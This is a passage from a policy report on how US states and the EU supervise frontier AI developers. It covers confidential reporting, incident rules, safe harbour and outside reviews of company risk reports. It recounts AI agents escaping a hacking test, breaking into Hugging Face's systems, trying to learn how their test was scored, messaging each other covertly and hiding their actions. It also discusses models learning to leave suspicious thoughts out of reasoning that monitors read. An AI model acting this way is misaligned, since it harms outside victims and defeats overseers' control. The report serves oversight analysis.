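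The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It can demand documents, and the Act lets it run its own evaluations when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the EU's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can request access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

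### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take most of their definitions from California law. The table draws mainly on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for company disclosure statements; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
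| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Content for the public | Framework; report on each released model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit |
| Audience in government | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
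| Timing of internal-risk summaries and incident reports | Summaries every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets; incidents within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours | Summaries every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the agency; incidents within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

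The first version of New York's law went further and would have let the Attorney General read developers' unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's. New York kept one useful difference. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new office can write its own rules. It may therefore be able to specify what a good report contains without a new law.

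Illinois has the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and examines its internal controls. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes.

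The state receives the redacted audit report, so ordinarily no official sees everything the auditor saw. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text one chamber passed), even an official who asks for the report gets a redacted copy. The redactions protect trade secrets, but the state has to trust an auditor whom the developer chose and paid.

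Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are in practice a national standard, because developers operate their models in all three states. That is probably right for published documents, since a company gains little from writing three frameworks. The argument does not extend to confidential reports, because each state will have its own readers, rules and secure storage.

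### Federal law

As of December 2026, Congress had not passed a federal equivalent of these laws or a statute overriding them. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's law, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Another order in June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, and the White House Accord of September is also voluntary.

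Two proposals in Congress could change this. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced the draft by December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

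Obernolte and Trahan also back the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Representative Scott Franklin. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

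The details of a federal law matter more than whether it replaces the state ones. If Congress overrode SB 53 and required equivalent reports to a federal agency with better technical staff, regulators would probably learn more. If Congress overrode the state laws before passing a replacement, California could lose the quarterly summaries just as companies hand more of their research to models.

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

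Bommasani and colleagues recommended an ethos of "trust but verify" in their 2025 report advising California on frontier AI. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains how SB 53 applies that ethos. Its account is sympathetic, as its lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the 2025 report.

The argument for SB 53 is that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, because AI changes so quickly, but if they wait for better evidence, people may be hurt first. The law is meant to produce that evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose what they did. Officials check the claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

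Before any of these laws passed, Kolt and colleagues similarly argued that if developers reported safety-critical information, governments could write better-targeted rules and developers could manage their own risks better. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

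Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". Transparency can still be the right starting point, but California's law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Ronald Reagan made the phrase "trust, but verify" famous while negotiating a missile treaty with the Soviet Union that let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases. SB 53 gives officials no comparable right to inspect a developer.

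Ziosi and colleagues concede that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also identify choices officials still have to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to prioritize incident reports. If a framework is vague, the Attorney General has little to enforce.

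### The first year

In the first year of confidential filings, a developer that kept to the default schedule would have sent three or four internal-use summaries by December 2026. The public doesn't know how many arrived, who read them or whether anyone asked a follow-up question. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The law requires no such report on the internal-use summaries, so information about them could remain unpublished indefinitely.

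California's leaders have acted as though the law is too weak. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on September 18, 2026, to develop AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed tougher rules. Newsom also signed two bills that would give the state more help to check AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which the California State Assembly analysis describes as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

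In November a state report recommended that California set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and use, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Under the proposals, the state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), is promotional, but the proposals directly address the gaps in SB 53.

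On December 7 legislators introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed the bill in *RTFB*, subject to technical fixes, saying it would bring the law "closer to what it should have been in the first place". The bill gives officials no new powers over N4 until the Legislature acts.

### Can officials judge what they receive?

The state would find it harder to understand the summaries than to keep up with their number. If ten developers each filed every quarter, it would receive 40 summaries a year, which two or three people could read carefully. But an official reading Northfield's figures on human review, for instance, would need to know enough to ask what was left out.

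Few people have the knowledge to assess these reports, and developers can pay them more than a state can. Among contributors to the Carnegie report, for example, Michael Chen has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has gone to OpenAI. Such moves can spread expertise in both directions, but a regulator that keeps losing such people will depend more on the companies' own explanations.

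States can also borrow experts from independent verifiers, as SB 813 envisages, or charge developers for the cost of oversight, as Illinois will. And an agency has more reason to hire technical staff once it has technical reports to read. Lack of expertise is therefore a weak argument for delaying reporting requirements.

Even an excellent scientist can't tell from a one-sentence summary whether a "low" risk is low, and SB 53 gives California's officials no right to see the tests. The power to demand the underlying assessment would probably help them more than several new employees would.

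### Will the files stay confidential?

A government that collects information about every developer's weaknesses in one place gives hackers an attractive target. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. The agency found no evidence that they had copied the files, but it had to warn the plants that outsiders might have read them. A state emergency office could suffer a similar breach, since even an agency that specialises in cybersecurity did.

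California's restrictions on access reduce the danger from careless or curious staff. The state also holds little worth stealing, since a short summary is unlikely to contain a working attack or a training method. But the details that would help a thief are often the ones an official needs. Kolt and colleagues' proposal to give governments everything makes this trade-off sharper, since a rival might pay a great deal for details of training runs that haven't started.

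Officials can read sensitive material without keeping a copy. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read it on site and leave it there, and California could let developers require the same of state officials. An official might read Northfield's full assessment at the company's office and take away only the conclusions and a list of open questions. The company would have to preserve the original so that it couldn't quietly rewrite the assessment after an accident. Reading on site is slower than receiving reports by email, but the delay would be tolerable with a few dozen reports a year.

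### Who defines safe?

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but lets each developer choose the thresholds and tests used to identify it. Martino Lena criticises the EU Code for similarly letting developers decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Even if the AI Office reads a full report, it may not notice that a choice that looks technical was a judgement about values.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests of whether the model could do dangerous tasks, some of which it refused. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done those tasks. If a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50, it scores 80% when refusals count as successes, 30% when they count as failures, and 60% when they are left out. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it, but another company could choose differently, and a regulator who compared only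 the scores would be misled.

There is a case for letting developers choose their own thresholds and tests. A threshold written into law in 2025 might already be useless, and companies that can experiment may find better tests. Developers are also legally bound by what they write, but this rewards vagueness. If Northfield promises that experts will review half of all changes to its training code, the Attorney General can sue when the share falls to 34%. Promising "appropriate human review" instead would make a lawsuit much less likely, but might also make its models less safe.

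Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers make such judgements. Companies would be free to make their own choice at each point but would have to record it and their reasons. This would make reports easier to compare while letting methods change as the science develops. A company could still give a persuasive explanation for a bad choice, so regulators also need to set some minimum standards for the worst dangers, as California's November report recommends.

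### Can the public tell whether anyone acts?

Confidential supervision can fail even when officials understand the problem, as it has in banking. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve later admitted that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Depositors and most investors did not know about the warnings, so they could not protect themselves or press the supervisors to do more.

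An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose Northfield reported for three quarters in a row that experts were reviewing a shrinking share of N4's work, and officials filed each summary without replying. Northfield would have obeyed the law, but the public would not know about the decline, and the company might take the officials' silence as approval.

Kolt and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing that independent experts and other developers also receive the reports, so that they could raise the alarm if officials did nothing. But these readers would also be bound by confidentiality, and rival developers may prefer not to draw attention to a problem they share.

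The regulator could also publish a quarterly notice about its own work, giving the number of summaries it received, how many a technical expert read, how many led to questions, and how long companies took to answer. Because there are so few developers, the notice should leave out anything that would identify one of them. These figures would not reveal how N4 works or how to attack it. California's Office of Emergency Services could start publishing them in 2027 with its first incident report, because SB 53 exempts the summaries from records requests but does not prohibit the office from saying how many it has read.

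## Reporting incidents

Victims and regulators need a separate report when something goes wrong, because a quarterly summary would come too late to warn them about an intrusion that lasts three days. Developers also need to know which events to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that experts have not agreed on a definition of an AI incident. Its working definition includes "near misses", events that could have caused harm but didn't, but the laws on frontier AI mostly cover severe harm that has already happened.

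### From alert to lessons learned

Suppose Northfield AI's monitoring software reports at 2 a.m. on a Monday that a machine used to test N4 has contacted an outside website. The table follows this invented incident from the alert to the final lessons.

| Step | What Northfield can know | What it may still have wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internal alert, Monday 2 a.m. | A time, a machine and an outside address | Whether N4, an employee or a hacker was responsible |
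| Triage, first hour | Which test was running, and whether the activity is continuing | How serious it is, and whether earlier alerts were part of it |
| Notice to those harmed, same day | Whose passwords or systems appear in the logs | What N4 did with them, and whether there are other victims |
| Notice to authorities, within days | The likely cause, the known victims and the steps taken so far | The full damage |
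| Public statement, days or weeks | What other people can do to protect themselves | Why N4 acted as it did |
| Investigation, weeks or months | The order of events, checked against the victims' own logs | Anything the logs missed or someone erased |
| Follow-up, months | Which repairs staff have made and tested | Whether the repairs would stop a different failure |

Staff make their hardest decision during triage, when they must judge how serious an alert is before they know its cause. If they are unsure, they should pause the test first, because stopping a test by mistake wastes a few hours, while letting a real intrusion continue can do far more harm.

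A company should tell victims about an incident before it understands the cause, because they may need to change passwords that night. They may also have evidence that the company lacks. The public can usually wait a little longer, especially if an announcement would point attackers to an unfixed flaw.

Reports this early will contain mistakes. If officials punish honest mistakes, lawyers will hold each report until every detail is certain, which will be too late to help. The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, let a company file an incomplete first report and complete it later, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). A good first report separates confirmed facts from suspicions and gives a date for the next update. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a dated correction keeps a record of what an organisation knew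 and why its account changed, and that the real failure would be changing a claim silently.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also tried to hide some of what they had done.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, according to the technical report it published on August 26. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted security staff to suspicious activity. They correctly traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

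On July 5, after an internal server failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline and cut off the agents' access. The next day they told JFrog, the maker of the server's software, about the flaw the agents had used. Testing resumed on July 7. The leaders handling the response did not realise that agents had been sending one another messages, although another team had noticed the messages in May.

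The agents reached the internet again on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. This was a good early report because it stated what was still unknown and advised users to replace their access tokens anyway. DW reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

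On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, and on July 20 staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI therefore learned partly from its victim that it was responsible, which Willison (2026) picks out as a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

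OpenAI publicly confirmed its role on July 21, one day after it made the connection, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and 24 days after the June alert. Most of the delay came before OpenAI made the connection, because staff had not combined what different teams had already seen.

### What later reports corrected

OpenAI (2026) called its first statement preliminary and added dated updates above the original text instead of rewriting it. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published a separate investigation on August 26, under terms that kept them from judging OpenAI's response. The table compares the July 21 statement with what readers learned later.

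| Subject | OpenAI's statement of July 21 | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | A "pre-release" model | A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (July 28) |
| Scale | No number of agents | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and about 1,200 exchanged messages (METR and Redwood, August 26) |
| Others affected | None mentioned | Four accounts on four other services (July 28); an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal (August 26) |
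| Detection | OpenAI's security team found the activity itself | Staff had missed the significance of signs in May, June and early July (August 26) |
| Agents' aim | To obtain solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, since they could already produce answers (METR and Redwood, August 26) |

The correction about detection matters most for judging OpenAI. The August report shows that the monitoring tool raised the alarm before the attack, but the people who responded did not see how serious it was. In July, a reader could have concluded that the monitoring had worked, only a little late. The number of agents also considerably changed the public's understanding of the incident, since earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

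Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents. Hugging Face's detailed report, from late July, included computer code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost all prose. Outside experts could therefore examine the victim's account more closely than that of the company responsible.

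OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the alert was real and the staff knew its source, so under this rule they would have had to pause the test. But the rule helps only if OpenAI's system classes such an alert as severe, and a company that can't yet recognise a new kind of failure may rate it too low.

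### What the law required

Under California's SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

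New York and Illinois use much the same list but set shorter deadlines. In Illinois, the reporting period begins when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The state must also give the public a way to report incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. DLA Piper (2025) lists these incidents as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines in days and adds serious cybersecurity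 breaches to the list.

The last column below shows when a report would have been due if each rule had applied to the Hugging Face attack and the clock had started on July 20, when OpenAI found the connection. The Illinois deadlines come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and the securities rule from Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

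| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Due date in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | August 4 |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | July 23 |
| Illinois, from January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; for imminent danger, police or a public safety authority | July 23 |
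| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office | July 25 |
| US securities rule | Four business days after a public company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Investors and the public | July 24, if the company had decided on July 20 |

OpenAI's public statement came before every deadline in the table. But each deadline is counted from when somebody recognises the incident, and OpenAI took a long time to do that. A company could meet all five deadlines and still fail to act on a warning for weeks. The securities rule leaves particular room for delay, because its deadline is counted from when the company decides that the incident is material.

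### Below the threshold in California

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

That reading is easy to defend for most of the definition, since the attack injured nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The clause about deception is less clear. ExploitGym measured hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception doesn't obviously apply. But the agents seem to have been trying mainly to fool the test's scoring system, not OpenAI's security staff, and for the clause to apply, the state would also have to find a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow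 spoke 16 days before the August reports described the agents' attempts at concealment, and those reports gave officials good reason to reconsider the question.

OpenAI now wants the law to also require reports of conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The word "could" would bring in some near misses. But the definition protects only third parties, so OpenAI might not have had to report the agents' takeover of its own server on July 5.

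No general federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Merken and Scarcella explain that all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. They add that the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, can act against deceptive claims about safety. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone unless there is also a data breach, harm to consumers or an effect on investors.

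### Reported in Europe

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting rules. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think the attack was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

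The case for a duty to report seems stronger. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that have broken into another company's servers are no longer in a contained test, whatever their developer intended. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance also stresses that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale in July. If the research prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident, although the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same.

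Other incidents show how much reporting depends on the company's own judgment. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that OpenAI also didn't report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Ten days earlier, Hennis (2026) had written in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the company did file a report on that incident. Euractiv is probably right, since it separates the three cases and specifies which of them OpenAI reported, but the public can't check because these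 reports are confidential.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying reporting by Euronews, says that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring in October. The office had decided that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The inquiry also covers an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

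### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published a brief by Zaheed Kara on how to close these gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, their victims and government testers, and not through the compulsory reporting systems. It recommends that policymakers:

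1. require reports of near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. test "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
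7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

The simplest improvement is for reporting rules to cover tests and internal use, because that would settle the European argument about exemptions. Near misses are harder to cover. Even at a rate just under 0.01%, the upper limit Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1's workarounds, a company monitoring ten million outputs a week would find nearly 1,000 cases, and no state office could read a report on each. Companies could instead count minor cases in their quarterly summaries and report separately whenever a model gains access to a system it was not supposed to control.

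OpenAI would have met that test on July 5. A 72-hour deadline would have made its report due on July 8, the day the agents reached the internet again and three days before they entered Hugging Face's systems. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on July 20, a week after the attack ended. Officials probably could not have intervened in time even with the faster report. But to write it, staff would have had to ask other teams what they had seen, and they might have learned about the agents' messages.

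European developers already have a partial model for reporting near misses. Hennis points out that the Code of Practice mentions near misses three times. Signatories must consider them when identifying risks, and they can be grounds for reassessing a framework or updating a model report. But the Code doesn't ask companies to send the AI Office a separate report on each near miss.

Tracing agents is partly a technical problem, because an agent that can escape from a test may also be able to remove a label identifying its owner. A simpler measure would be for each developer to keep a round-the-clock contact point where victims could send suspicious server names and addresses for staff to check against their own records. This would have helped Hugging Face, whose evidence included an OpenAI server name. OpenAI might have found the connection several days earlier.

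Preserving data is difficult because repairs can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its server in early July, it cleared the agents' messages from the working system. Staff had saved the old server's storage, which later helped investigators, but no AI incident law required them to. After the attack, several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, and Alabama's sent a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. By then, a less careful company might already have lost the most important records.

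A voluntary agreement among frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, lets them share information about security flaws, threats and worrying new abilities, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Outsiders know little about how companies use it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's statement, so if OpenAI had shared its May observations, both companies might have checked their own tests earlier.

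### Aviation and the case for safe harbour

The airline industry learned a similar lesson about near misses. On December 1, 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

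The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. NASA staff remove identifying details before sharing a report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

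An AI company's lawyers may likewise worry that a report of a near miss will become evidence in a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting developers from liability for taking part in a reporting system. The EU's Code already states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That helps a little, but a regulator or a victim's lawyer can still use the facts in the report.

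A pilot who reports a mistake wants to keep their licence and usually gained nothing from the mistake. An AI company can profit from running risky tests quickly, so if reporting an incident spared it any penalty, it might file reports and carry on with the tests. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but rivals could easily guess which AI company had filed a report. Pilots also know that radar and flight recorders may reveal what they leave out, while an AI developer usually controls nearly all the evidence about its own tests.

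Aviation has a voluntary reporting system, but airlines must also report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining compulsory and voluntary reports for AI as well. Safe harbour without a compulsory minimum would let companies choose which failures to report.

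A safe harbour for AI should therefore protect incident reports but not the conduct they describe. Developers could promptly report near misses to an agency with no power to fine them, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and regulators would agree not to base penalties on those reports. Regulators could still order repairs, and victims could still sue using other evidence. A company that hid an important fact would lose the protection. Under this scheme, OpenAI could have reported the takeover of its server on July 5 without risking a fine for it, but would have had no protection for what its agents did to Hugging Face after testing resumed.

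## Outside reviewers with access to confidential material

Some of a developer's evidence about its own tests is too sensitive to publish. An outside reviewer can read it in confidence and say publicly whether it supports the developer's claims. Readers no longer depend on the developer's word alone, but they have to trust a reviewer who saw only what the developer agreed to show.

### From private evidence to a public conclusion

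Suppose Northfield AI tells the public that its internal model N4 is very unlikely to sabotage the company's research, and invites a reviewer to check. The review has six steps, and Northfield can influence all of them.

| Step | Who controls it | How it can bias the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Northfield proposes the question and the dates; the reviewer can refuse | The reviewer answers an easy question and never gets to ask the awkward one |
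| Access | Northfield | Staff supply summaries instead of raw logs, or leave out a bad week |
| Confidentiality terms | Both, by contract | The reviewer may be unable to reveal that Northfield refused a request |
| Checking | The reviewer | With little time, the reviewer relies on Northfield's own explanations |
| Company review | Northfield | Northfield cuts the evidence against it, or the reviewer softens the text to avoid cuts |
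| Publication | The reviewer, unless Northfield has a veto | An unfavourable review never appears |

A reviewer that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please it, which can bias any of these steps. METR's policy is to take no payment for these assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. It used about $400,000 worth while investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Free use is a weaker incentive than fees because METR can't pay salaries with it. The need for continued access may be a stronger incentive, because a reviewer known for its access to frontier developers loses a great deal if they stop inviting it back, whoever pays its staff.

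### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR followed these steps with Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic had written a report arguing that two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, along with its planned redactions for the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out ten weeks later, after written questions, calls and several revisions by both organizations.

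METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which its judgement would depend. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing suspicious thoughts in its reasoning. A model trained that way may learn to leave such thoughts out, and a reviewer could then read thousands of pages of reasoning without learning what the model was actually doing. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, staff looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Staff may have had no reason to look harder until an outsider asked, so the first answer may not have been an attempt to hide anything.

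METR asked to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic let METR approach staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's, which is reassuring but weak evidence. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models, and METR's view of Opus 4's abilities partly depended on those estimates.

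Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions as well. METR considered what kind of information was removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any were relevant to its disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. California's law does not require an outside opinion on redactions.

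METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. The public knows there were more issues earlier only because METR included the old count in a footnote.

Some later reviews were more critical. In March METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible sabotage risk, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer of N4 would have no such evidence, because only Northfield's staff use it. In May METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought a staff survey Anthropic cited was little evidence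 of the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

That section had no specific redactions for METR to judge. Anthropic had relied on private evidence and summarised it, and METR did not review whether leaving the rest out was appropriate. A company can thus avoid some scrutiny by summarising its evidence instead of publishing it with redactions.

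### Redaction statements

METR now opens its reviews with a redaction summary, a statement of what the company was allowed to cut, whether it cut anything, and whether the cuts affected the conclusions. The content of this statement depends on the contract. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto their entire October 2026 review. They could report that Anthropic had made no redactions. For two reviews published on November 5, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on the missing information.

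The larger of the two reviews, by METR, examined how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the review and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, which covers only well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

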